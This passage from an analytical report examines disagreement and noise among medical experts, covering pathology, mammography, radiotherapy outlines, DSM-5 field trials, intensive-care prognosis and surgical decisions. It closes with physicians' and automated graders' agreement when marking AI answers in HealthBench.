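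The reference diagnoses are weakest for the 72 lesions on which no five experts agreed. The researchers let the most experienced panel member decide these cases. That expert diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven, and melanoma in situ least often. Of the 72 disputed lesions, 37 were labeled invasive melanoma and six melanoma in situ. One person's level noise may therefore have become part of the reference diagnoses in the cases where the correct diagnosis was most in doubt.

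### Mammograms and tumour outlines

A missed cancer often comes to light later, so radiologists can check mammogram readings against patients' outcomes instead of a panel's judgment. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of them from women with cancer. On average, the radiologists missed 16% of the cancers and raised false alarms for 36% of the women without cancer. Individual radiologists missed between 3% and 37% of the cancers, and their false alarm rates ranged from 15% to 66%.

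The range in false alarms is much better evidence of real differences between radiologists than the range in missed cancers. With only 30 cancers, the best and worst of 28 equally skilled radiologists could differ by as much as 27 percentage points by luck, close to the 34 points observed. With 170 healthy women, luck would produce a gap of about 15 points, but the actual gap was 51. Some radiologists were much more willing than others to raise an alarm, which is level noise. Skill mattered too. The seven who didn't routinely read mammograms missed about as many cancers as the others, but raised false alarms for 44% of healthy women, compared with 34% for the others.

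Both error rates also depend on what counts as an alarm. More than half of the false alarms were mammograms that the radiologist had rated "probably benign." Counting all such mammograms as negative would lower the average false alarm rate to 16% but raise the share of cancers missed to 26%.

Error rates are very different in real screening. *Screening mammography* reports results for 54,808 screenings in the Copenhagen region in 2012 and 2013, each read by two radiologists. The first readers raised false alarms for 2.9% of healthy women and missed 34% of cancers. About 1% of the women screened in Denmark had cancer, compared with 15% in the test, and people who know that a test contains many cancers are likely to report more of them. The two countries' habits and definitions may also differ. Whatever the reasons, error rates from a test set are a poor guide to error rates in a clinic, even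 though the test shows that radiologists differ.

In radiotherapy, an oncologist draws an outline on a scan to mark the tissue that should receive radiation. In *Inter-observer variability of clinical target volume delineation in radiotherapy treatment*, 18 oncologists from different institutions outlined the same two pancreatic cancers. For the wider treatment area, the standard deviation of the volume was 28.8% of the average in one case and 20.0% in the other. On average, two oncologists would differ by about 33% in the first case and 23% in the second. This is roughly half or less of the noise among the insurer's underwriters, but the difference can still be a lot of healthy tissue. The oncologists varied more over the smaller area meant to receive an extra dose. In *Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk*, Baier, Koelbl and colleagues (2026) found nearly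 twofold differences in target size even among ten senior oncologists outlining the same throat cancer.

Two outlines of equal size can still be in different places, so researchers also measure overlap. The usual score is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, which gives 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. *Interobserver variability in target volume delineation in definitive radiotherapy* describes doctors at 16 Chinese cancer centres who outlined three cancers of the oesophagus. They largely agreed on the tumour itself, but for the affected lymph nodes the overlap was as low as 0.37. Ten of them then outlined the cases again with a written protocol, and the lowest overlap for the nodes rose to 0.64. The protocol seems to have helped most with the nodes, where the doctors had disagreed most. In most cases it made no difference to the outlines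 of the tumour or the wider area around it.

### What second opinions change

Elmore and colleagues simulated second opinions by combining the breast pathologists' independent readings. If the first two pathologists agreed, the researchers used their diagnosis. If not, the researchers added a third reading and used the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed. With a second opinion on every slide, the share of diagnoses that differed from the panel's fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. Two diagnoses reached this way agreed 79.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for two single readings.

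Getting a second opinion only when the pathologist wanted one or the laboratory's policy required it reduced the error rate to 19.2%, almost as much of a reduction as getting one on every slide. Most American laboratories with a policy require a second reading for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Checking only those diagnoses reduced the rate to 23.9%, a change small enough to be chance, because pathologists seldom disagree about invasive cancer. The lowest rate, 14.3%, came from using only pathologists who read at least ten breast cases a week.

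For atypia, the error rate started at 52.2% and stayed above 34% under every strategy. A majority vote makes a diagnosis more reliable when most readers would get it right, but on many atypia slides most readers didn't choose atypia. Some of the improvement also comes from the rule for three-way splits, which takes the middle diagnosis. All three readers differed in 12% of the atypia assessments, and the middle diagnosis is then nearly always atypia. That answer would count as correct even though two of the three pathologists had chosen other diagnoses.

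Second opinions did much less for skin lesions. In Piepkorn and colleagues' simulation, which followed the same procedure, errors fell only from 47.9% to 44.8%. Diagnoses more severe than the panel's fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but milder ones barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.7%. For moderately abnormal moles, second opinions made milder diagnoses slightly more common. Averaging or voting can cancel errors in different directions, but it can't correct a tendency that most readers share. If the panel was right, second opinions left nearly all of the serious errors in place, though if the panel was too severe, many of those milder diagnoses weren't errors.

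These simulations assume that the second pathologist doesn't know the first one's diagnosis. In a survey that Elmore and colleagues cite, only about half of pathologists said they usually hide their diagnosis when they ask a colleague for a second opinion. For the other half, a colleague's agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears, as it is for an insurer whose second underwriter has already heard the first one's view.

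The Danish screening programme shows the effect of a second reader on real patients. Of 578 cancers, the first radiologists found 379 and the second radiologists found 356. Two readings and a consensus decision together found 416. False alarms fell from 1,560 for the first readers to 1,288 after consensus. The second reader therefore improved accuracy, not just agreement, although the programme still missed 28% of the cancers.

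Haggenmüller and colleagues recommend that two pathologists read every suspicious skin lesion, but they doubt there are enough pathologists to do it. They see AI as a possible substitute, citing a large breast screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found as many cancers as the usual pairs of radiologists, with much less reading. That result doesn't show whether AI made one radiologist's readings more like another's. Radiologists who all follow the same software would agree more even when it was wrong. The software also has to be trained on somebody's diagnoses, and training it on the German lesions would mean treating the 72 that one expert decided as just as certain as the 424 on which all eight agreed.

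## Psychiatrists and intensive-care doctors assessing the same patients

Psychiatrists gather most of their evidence by talking to the patient, so two of them may disagree partly because they have heard different things. A pathologist who rereads a slide, by contrast, sees the same cells each time. Intensive-care doctors have plenty of measurements but must combine them into a forecast of whether the patient will live.

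### Two interviews with the same patient

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the symptoms required for each diagnosis. Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the association tested draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) reports that about 280 clinicians, including psychiatrists, psychologists and counsellors, received roughly four hours of training and then interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86% of these patients had a second interview with a different clinician between four hours and two weeks later.

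The researchers chose both clinicians at random from those who had never met the patient, and neither knew the other's conclusion. Each clinician interviewed the patient in the usual way and then went through a computerised checklist of the criteria. Many patients had several disorders at once, and the researchers did not exclude them or anyone whose symptoms were unclear.

In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013), 23 diagnoses had enough patients for a reasonably precise kappa, counting adults and children separately. Five had a kappa of at least 0.60, nine fell between 0.40 and 0.59, and nine were lower. The table shows some of these diagnoses, including those with the highest and lowest kappas.

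| Diagnosis | Kappa | Range across centres | The trials' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder, children | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 | Good |
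| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one centre | Good |
| Major depression, adults | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one centre | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety and depression, adults | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 | Unacceptable |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent, children | −0.03 | one centre | Unacceptable |

Clarke and colleagues interpret the kappa used here as the chance that the second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first did, minus the chance that the second makes it when the first did not. In Houston, the kappa for major depression was 0.25 and about 36% of patients had the disorder, which implies chances of 52% and 27%. Two clinicians would have agreed on about 65% of patients, compared with 54% by chance. For PTSD in the same group of patients, the two chances were 82% and 13%.

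The Houston results also include a third opinion on some patients, whom the researchers selected because their own clinic had recorded them as currently depressed. Of the 57 such patients who had both interviews, only 28 received a diagnosis of major depression from either trial clinician. The criteria for major depression hadn't changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the disagreement with the clinic.

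The lowest kappa in the table, −0.03, is what we would expect for a disorder found in 3% of patients if no child received the diagnosis from both clinicians. It is the least certain figure, because only seven of the children selected for self-injury had both interviews. Another centre also had seven, and the researchers set aside its kappa of 0.77 as too imprecise. The kappa of zero for mixed anxiety and depression is more certain, because it combines two centres and the results for children were almost as poor.

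Reliability also varied between centres. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, a gap too large to be due to chance. The disorder was about equally common in both places, so the difference must come from how clear the cases were or how the clinicians worked. Even if average reliability is high nationally, the diagnosis at a particular clinic may depend heavily on who makes it.

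### Whether the patients changed

The two clinicians in the field trials didn't judge an identical case, so the trials were not a pure noise audit. A patient may feel better a week later or remember something the first interview brought up. Clarke and colleagues chose an interval they thought was short enough that few patients would develop a disorder or recover from one. But a patient who only just meets the criteria can fall short of them after a very small change.

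Earlier trials often avoided this problem by having two clinicians rate the same interview, sometimes on videotape. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2010), in *Moving Toward DSM-5*, object that this leaves out major sources of error, such as patients' inconsistent answers from day to day and differences between interviewers. The 1974 sentencing experiment similarly removed differences between probation officers by using identical presentence reports. A shared recording better measures how clinicians interpret evidence, while two interviews come closer to what happens when a patient sees a different doctor.

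Changes in the patients probably don't explain most of the disagreement over depression. Patients also rated their own symptoms at both visits, and *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that the reliability of their depression ratings exceeded 0.6. Part of the gap between that and the clinicians' kappa of 0.28 arises because a yes-or-no diagnosis loses information. If we took bell-curve scores with a reliability of 0.6 and counted everyone in the top half as depressed, kappa would be about 0.41. That is still well above 0.28, although patients may have rated themselves more consistently because they remembered their earlier ratings. The clinicians could see these ratings before each interview, so they disagreed despite starting with fairly similar information.

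Regier and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement came from patients with several disorders. Suppose a veteran has PTSD, low mood, constant worry and a drinking problem. One clinician might record four diagnoses, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms and records one. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three, which is roughly the pattern in Houston. If this is right, many clinicians noticed the same symptoms but differed over how to divide them up, as the breast pathologists seem to have done with atypia. The researchers don't test this explanation directly, as they might by checking whether some clinicians habitually gave more diagnoses than others.

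The editorial also attributes the disagreement to the criteria, which cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment and don't address the anxiety that often accompanies depression. Having the same written list of symptoms was not enough to make the two clinicians agree.

### Whether a kappa of 0.40 is good

The association presented the trials as a success. David Kupfer, who led the revision, referred in the association's newspaper, Psychiatric News (2012), to "the good to very good reliability of most diagnoses". That is correct under the labels the trials used, since 14 of the 23 kappas were at least 0.40. But in the field trials for the third edition, published in 1980, "good" meant a kappa above 0.7, and only major neurocognitive disorder would have met that standard.

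In a January 2012 commentary, before the results came out, leaders of the revision argued that psychiatry shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. They cited studies in which doctors examined the same patients twice for anaemia, skin infections or pelvic abnormalities, with kappas mostly below 0.6 and some below 0.3. They proposed treating 0.4 to 0.6 as a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 as acceptable, though the published trials called the lower range "questionable". *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (Psychiatric Times, 2012) called the commentary "disturbing" and complained that psychiatrists were being asked to settle for reliability that had long been considered unacceptable.

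Critics had a good reply to the comparison with medicine, because the researchers who studied skin infections had themselves described their kappas of about 0.4 as poor. The critics' other comparison, with the 1980 edition's trials, is less convincing. Those trials achieved an overall kappa of 0.66 among patients who had two separate interviews, but Regier and colleagues note that many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, so the researchers combined them into broad classes such as anxiety disorders. Two clinicians who disagree about which anxiety disorder a patient has will still agree on the class.

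The labels seem too generous if "good" has its ordinary meaning. A kappa of 0.40 for alcohol use disorder counted as "good", and about 29% of the Houston patients had the disorder. If one clinician diagnosed a patient with it, a second would therefore have had a 57% chance of making the same diagnosis. The kappas were low because the patients were more complicated and the interviews less controlled than in earlier trials, which makes lower expectations reasonable but doesn't make the diagnoses any more dependable for patients.

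Saying that "most diagnoses" passed also gives a rare disorder as much weight as a common one. At the four adult centres that studied major depression, 19% to 37% of patients had that diagnosis. The editorial estimates that about a third of patients in a general psychiatric practice might not get a reliable diagnosis from a single interview. This is a rough figure that combines results from different centres, but it gives a better idea of the problem than the number of diagnoses that passed.

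### Estimating the chance of death in intensive care

Intensive-care doctors often have to estimate how likely a patient is to die, and the estimate can affect what treatment they offer. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* (Peringa, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 20 clinicians read the same patient cases and estimated each patient's probability of death, from 0% to 100%. Because they all judged the same written cases, differences between their estimates can't be due to patients changing between interviews.

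The clinicians gave different probabilities for the same patient. Some also gave higher probabilities on average than others, a difference called level noise. The researchers also measured occasion noise by repeating the third case as the 51st without telling the clinicians. With 47 cases in between, the clinicians were unlikely to remember their first answer, and their two estimates were inconsistent.

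The pilot is useful mainly as a demonstration. A single repeated case can't show how inconsistent clinicians are in general, because how much their estimates can vary depends on the patient. A patient who is almost certain to survive will get a low estimate of the risk of death on any day, while one whose prospects are unclear might get 30% one day and 60% the next. Peringa and colleagues use the results to illustrate the kinds of noise and do not calculate stable pattern noise.

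Peringa and colleagues recommend two remedies, neither of which the pilot tested. The first is to average independent estimates, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of estimates if the clinicians' errors are unrelated. For example, if single estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of four would have one of 10. But doctors who discuss a patient on the morning round are likely to share some errors, and they concede that fully independent judgments aren't always possible on a ward.

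The second remedy is an algorithm. APACHE IV calculates a patient's probability of death from a fixed set of facts, so it always gives the same answer for the same data. Some noise can still enter through the data, because one input is a person's judgment of how conscious the patient is.

Peringa and colleagues cite an earlier study of 827 real patients, by Cox and others, as evidence that this improves accuracy. They compare predictions by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a patient who died had received a higher estimate than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The doctors scored 0.68 and APACHE IV scored 0.83. Experienced doctors in that study were not significantly more accurate than medical students, which fits the finding that years in the job made little difference for underwriters or judges.

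Noise alone probably doesn't explain the large gap between 0.68 and 0.83. Peringa and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors and the algorithm had different information. Suppose the doctors' estimates were the algorithm's scores with random noise added, and that both followed bell curves. To lower the area from 0.83 to 0.68, noise would have to make up about three quarters of the variation in the doctors' estimates among patients with the same outcome. That much noise is possible, but it's more likely that the doctors also lacked some of the information or gave it the wrong weight.

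An algorithm can reduce noise only if doctors use its answer consistently. Peringa and colleagues expect doctors to treat the score as one consideration among several, and they cite research from other fields in which people lost accuracy by overriding algorithms too often. A survey of neurosurgeons by Williamson and colleagues, which Dlugos and colleagues summarise, suggests that this is a real problem. The surgeons estimated the chance that a patient with a severe brain injury would regain useful function within six months. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 10% to 40% in the control group and from 10% to 50% among surgeons who had seen an evidence-based prognosis, so the prognosis had not brought the estimates closer together.

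Disagreement about the prognosis matters because it goes along with disagreement about treatment. The odds that a surgeon would advise against operating were about 3% lower for each additional percentage point in the expected chance of recovery. This compounds, so the odds are about 60% lower for a surgeon who expects a 40% chance than for one who expects 10%.

### Treatment decisions and the 2025 review

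The most informative study of treatment decisions in the review by Dlugos and colleagues is a 1982 survey by Rutkow and colleagues, in which surgeons answered the same questions twice. In eight of the 19 test cases, fewer than 70% of the surgeons gave the more common answer on whether to operate. Two surgeons picked at random would agree on those cases at most 58% of the time.

The survey also included nine control cases, and in eight of them more than 95% of the surgeons agreed. This helps answer the objection that professionals take less care with hypothetical cases, because careless surgeons would have disagreed about the control cases too.

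We can use the survey to roughly estimate how much of the noise was occasion noise. The review gives a range for each case, such as 20% to 29% of answers reversed. At the midpoints of these ranges, surgeons contradicted themselves about 22% of the time, while two different surgeons contradicted each other about 32% of the time. Occasion noise would therefore account for about 70% of the noise variance, close to the 73% estimated for the pathologists who reread skin slides. The match may be partly luck, and some surgeons may have changed their minds permanently between the two surveys.

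Other evidence in the review is weaker than its description suggests. Dlugos and colleagues say that doctors had "significantly diverging opinions" about how to treat aneurysms (weakened, bulging arteries) in the brain. They report that in at least a third of cases, 10% or more of the doctors chose the opposite of the majority. If exactly 10% dissent, two doctors picked at random still agree 82% of the time.

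Studies of real practice avoid hypothetical cases, but factors other than the doctors' judgment also vary. Plant-based medicines made up between 0% and 40% of urologists' prescriptions for an enlarged prostate across European countries, even though the condition was about equally common. Differences in patients, prices and national habits may all contribute to that range. The review also credits a British programme of registries and guidelines for orthopaedic surgery with shorter hospital stays and fewer inappropriate operations. These average improvements don't show whether two surgeons would now make the same decision about the same patient.

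Of the 14 studies, Dlugos and colleagues classify eight as showing level noise and seven as showing pattern noise. Of those seven, five show stable pattern noise and three show occasion noise, with one study counted under both. They also record system noise in four studies. We can't tell from these counts which kind of noise is most common in medicine, because two of the reviewers assigned the categories by reading each study's description rather than calculating them from the data.

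Few of the study designs could separate the kinds of noise. Three studies were classified as showing occasion noise, but the review describes only one of them, Rutkow and colleagues' survey, as asking the same doctors about the same cases again. Another of the three tested trainee surgeons during a simulated operation and found that 63% made at least one unsafe decision while distracted. That is evidence that distraction is dangerous, but a distraction that makes everyone's decisions worse produces bias, and the 63% figure doesn't measure how much each trainee's decisions varied.

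Some of the classifications are also hard to defend. One study of critical care found that some doctors ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case. This is level noise by the review's own definitions, but the review's table lists it as stable pattern noise. Two studies that the review lists as showing system noise compared results at teaching hospitals with results elsewhere, so the doctors weren't judging the same patients.

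Dlugos and colleagues found only 14 studies largely because of how they searched. They looked in a single database for papers on medical decision making that used the words "noise" or "random variability", but medical researchers seldom call noise by that name. The 14 do not include the DSM-5 field trials or the study of 115 breast pathologists.

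## Physicians grading the same AI answers to health questions

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, measures how well chatbots answer health questions. To check the test's automated scoring, OpenAI had physicians independently mark the same answers. Researchers can treat the physicians' 60,896 published verdicts as a noise audit of experts who grade AI output.

### How the test works

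According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each criterion describes something a good or bad answer might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the points earned divided by the 22 available, so an answer that does everything right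 gets 1. If a grader decided that this answer's remark about very fine needles didn't address her fear, it would get 16/22, or 0.73.

Normally an AI model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The physicians' verdicts cover 34 "consensus criteria", which describe behaviour that physicians strongly agreed was important, such as directing people to urgent care in an emergency. But physicians who agree that a behaviour is important may still disagree about whether an answer shows it.

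Each case consists of a conversation, a chatbot's answer and a single criterion, which physicians mark "met" or "not met". The 186 physicians judged 29,511 cases, and 94% of the cases have exactly two verdicts.

### What "55% to 75%" describes

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the automated grader. That range is too low to be the simple percentage of verdicts that match, because two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and so agree about 78% of the time. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall, and on 30% in the most disputed of HealthBench's seven themes, whether the chatbot asks for missing information.

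The range probably refers to macro F1, which ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes when physicians were compared with one another. F1 for "met" is twice the number of cases both graders marked "met", divided by the total number of "met" verdicts the two gave. Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the equivalent for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

Physicians marked 77% of criteria "met". If two of them disagree on 22% of cases, both say "met" in about 66% and both say "not met" in about 12%. F1 is then 66 / 77 = 0.86 for "met" and 12 / 23 = 0.52 for "not met". The average of the two, macro F1, is 0.69, even though the physicians agree on 78% of cases. Quoting macro F1 as a percentage therefore makes physicians seem to disagree more often than they do.

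### Where the variation lies

Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the verdicts into three parts.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

The physicians' share is level noise. Its square root is 0.066, so a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts differs from the average by only six or seven percentage points. The criterion's share comes from answers meeting some criteria more often than others.

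Borgohain and Mariathas are wrong to interpret the whole remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise, because their model has no term for real differences between answers. If half of all answers met each criterion and every physician could tell exactly which half, there would be no noise. But neither the physician nor the criterion would explain any of the variation, so all of it would fall into the remainder.

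Their figures also contradict this reading. If the remainder were all noise, the noise variance would be 0.1477 + 0.0043 = 0.152, and two physicians would disagree on about 30% of cases (twice the variance), but they disagree on about 22%.

Borgohain and Mariathas don't separate the noise from the real differences, but a rough calculation from their published figures can do it:

1. The squared gap between two verdicts is 1 if the physicians disagree and 0 if they agree. Since they disagree 22% of the time, the average squared gap is 0.22.
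2. The variance within a case is half the average squared gap, or 0.11. This is system noise squared, so system noise is about 0.33 on the scale from 0 to 1.
3. Noise therefore makes up 0.11 / 0.1807 = 61% of the variance.
4. The other 39% reflects real differences between cases, so one physician's verdict has a reliability of about 0.39.

Subtracting level noise from 0.11 leaves about 0.106 for pattern noise. The other part of the remainder, about 0.042, comes from differences between answers that physicians can agree on.

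| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between criteria | 0.029 | 16% |
| Real differences between answers on the same criterion | 0.042 | 23% |
| Level noise | 0.004 | 2% |
| Pattern noise, including occasion noise | 0.106 | 59% |

The correction doesn't overturn the main finding about physicians. Pattern noise is still by far the largest part, and level noise is only about 4% of the noise variance. But physicians' verdicts contain more information about the answers than the 81.8% figure suggests.

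The physicians' reliability of 0.39 is close to that of the 1974 judges deciding whether to imprison a defendant, which was about 0.37. Part of the 0.39 arises because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Among answers judged on the same criterion, reliability falls to 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.11) = 0.28.

That lower figure is less certain, because physicians may interpret the same criterion differently. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this in their model, the criterion's share fell by half. If the half that was removed is noise, real differences between answers must be somewhat larger than the table shows, and reliability on a single criterion would be about 0.34. The estimate of 0.39 doesn't change, because it depends only on the total variance and how often pairs disagree.

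The reliability estimate depends on the mix of cases. If answers had met the criteria half the time instead of 77%, and physicians had still disagreed on 22% of cases, the total variance would have been 0.25 and reliability 0.56. The estimate also applies to a single verdict, not to a chatbot's overall score, which is much less noisy because it averages thousands of verdicts.

### How much is occasion noise

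No physician judged the same case twice, so the size of the occasion noise is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it might account for 20% to 40% of their remainder, but they base this guess on how often the breast pathologists repeated a diagnosis of atypia, which is a different task.

In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), three doctors and three nurse practitioners decided how urgently to respond to data from patients monitored at home. When they judged cases again, they matched their own earlier decisions 75.8% of the time, while two different clinicians matched 59.7% of the time. The ratio of the disagreement rates (24.2 / 40.3) would put occasion noise at about 60% of the noise variance, not far below the roughly 70% estimated for surgeons and for pathologists reading skin slides. But each clinician rejudged only 20 cases, and their self-agreement ranged from 55% to 95%. Clinicians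 may also mark written answers against a criterion more consistently than they judge how urgent a patient's condition is.

### Other physicians, other questions

Agreement on AI answers varies between studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed 84% of the time on whether answers from five AI models were correct, with an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 conversations on five aspects of how safely a chatbot handled suicide risk, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77.

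Broader ratings of quality can be far less reliable. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated replies to patients, with three rating each reply. A single clinician's rating of overall quality had a reliability of only 0.15 for the chatbot's replies and 0.05 for replies written by clinicians, a difference that could easily be chance. The low reliability therefore isn't peculiar to AI replies.

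In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, which concerned emergency care, experts' ratings had reliabilities near or below zero. Yet 65% to 79% of ratings were favourable, depending on which quality the experts were rating. If nearly all answers were about equally good, small differences of opinion would be enough to make the reliabilities this low.

*Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* gives some support to the idea that raters agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. For answers about diabetic kidney disease, kappa was 0.85 for safety, and single-rater reliability was 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. But even the empathy figure is well above the diabetes clinicians' 0.15. The studies used different answers, scales and raters, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording of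 the question.

Borgohain and Mariathas misleadingly contrast their 2.4% with the 0.43 agreement between clinicians in *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical AI tests. They suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may hide some of the structure in physicians' judgments. But the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in how harshly they grade, while the 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' average rating. The 0.43 corresponds to about 0.27 for one clinician, which is lower than HealthBench's 0.39.

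Asking clinicians which of two answers is better doesn't necessarily improve agreement either. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) analysed 1,325 pairs of AI answers to deliberately difficult clinical questions. At least two clinicians reviewed each pair and could choose either answer or call them equal. They were unanimous on 576 pairs (43%), and kappa for two clinicians was only 0.22. The answers in each pair may have been close in quality, but a developer choosing between two good models would face the same difficulty.

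### What predicted disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that predict which HealthBench cases physicians will disagree on. One was the answer's quality, which they measured by the share of verdicts that were "met". Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases when this share was above 94%, and on 38.5% when it was below half.

Part of this pattern is automatic, because physicians can't disagree much about an answer if nearly all its verdicts are "met". Borgohain and Mariathas therefore also measured quality without the case they were trying to predict. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. They conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. The evidence is stronger for good answers, because the group below half includes both very bad and borderline answers.

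The other useful predictor came from a separate group process in which physicians described the uncertainty in each conversation. These descriptions were available for 8,526 cases.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians split 28% of the time when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical uncertainty, the odds ratio against the same baseline was 1.01, or no detectable difference. Physicians may not know the right treatment but still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. If they don't know whether a patient is pregnant, however, each may imagine a different patient.

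This association does not establish cause, because conversations with missing information may also have criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the chatbot asked for the right details. In a second set of labels, physicians also split more often when the conversation lacked enough context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%), but that comparison has the same weakness.

Little else helped explain the disagreement. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that required a value judgment, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. Which criterion they were grading explained between 4% and 7%. A model using features such as answer length distinguished disputed cases from undisputed ones with an area under the curve of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. A model using numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485. An AI developer therefore couldn't use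 these methods to predict which cases need extra graders.

Borgohain and Mariathas take the small percentages as a sign that most disagreement can't be removed, but a factor can explain little of the variation and still cause a lot of disagreement. With two physicians per case, chance largely determines whether they split on a particular case. Suppose half the cases had a 10% probability of a split and the other half 34%. Knowing which group each case was in would explain only about 8% of the variation, even though the second group produced more than three quarters of the splits.

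### Changing the graders or changing the test

Excluding unusually lenient or severe physicians would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Even a perfect correction for each physician's severity would reduce the noise variance only from 0.11 to about 0.106, and disagreement from 22% to about 21%.

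The case for recruiting physicians who specialize in the topic they grade is harder to judge. Physicians who appeared to be judging cases in their own specialty agreed no more often than others, and no two specialties differed significantly in how much physicians disagreed about their cases. But the data didn't include the physicians' specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas had an AI model classify the cases, then guessed each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, so their test could easily have missed a real effect. Recruiting specialists could also make the grades more accurate without making them more consistent, because a kidney specialist might spot mistakes about kidney disease that two general practitioners would both overlook.

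Rewriting the test cases looks more promising. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of the 8,526 cases with descriptions. If they had disagreed on cases with missing context or ambiguous wording only as often as on cases with no uncertainty, the rate would have been about 13%. In the best case, where missing context and ambiguous wording caused all of the extra disagreement, rewriting could remove nearly a third of the disagreements.

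A developer who adds missing facts to a conversation also has to avoid removing what it tests. Real patients leave out important facts, and HealthBench deliberately tests whether a chatbot asks for them. In those conversations, it would be better to leave the facts out and state in the criterion which ones the chatbot must ask about. If a fact such as the patient's age or medication was left out by accident, adding it would do no harm.

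The grading criteria can also contain errors. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan with the help of eight physicians. More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original test, not from translation or differences between health systems. One set of criteria awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication, apparently because several physicians had contributed without reconciling their views. Another deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Graders could agree perfectly about whether an answer met these criteria and still give it the wrong score.

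### Automated graders on the same cases

Automated graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on the same 29,511 cases, and it scored 0.698. Physicians scored 0.672, each measured against the others who had judged the same case.

A model can score slightly higher than physicians on agreement with other physicians without being a better judge of medicine. If 80% of physicians would mark a case "met", a grader that always gives the most common verdict will agree with 80% of them, while two physicians picked at random will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An automated grader can therefore score higher just by staying closer to typical opinion, even when most physicians share an error.

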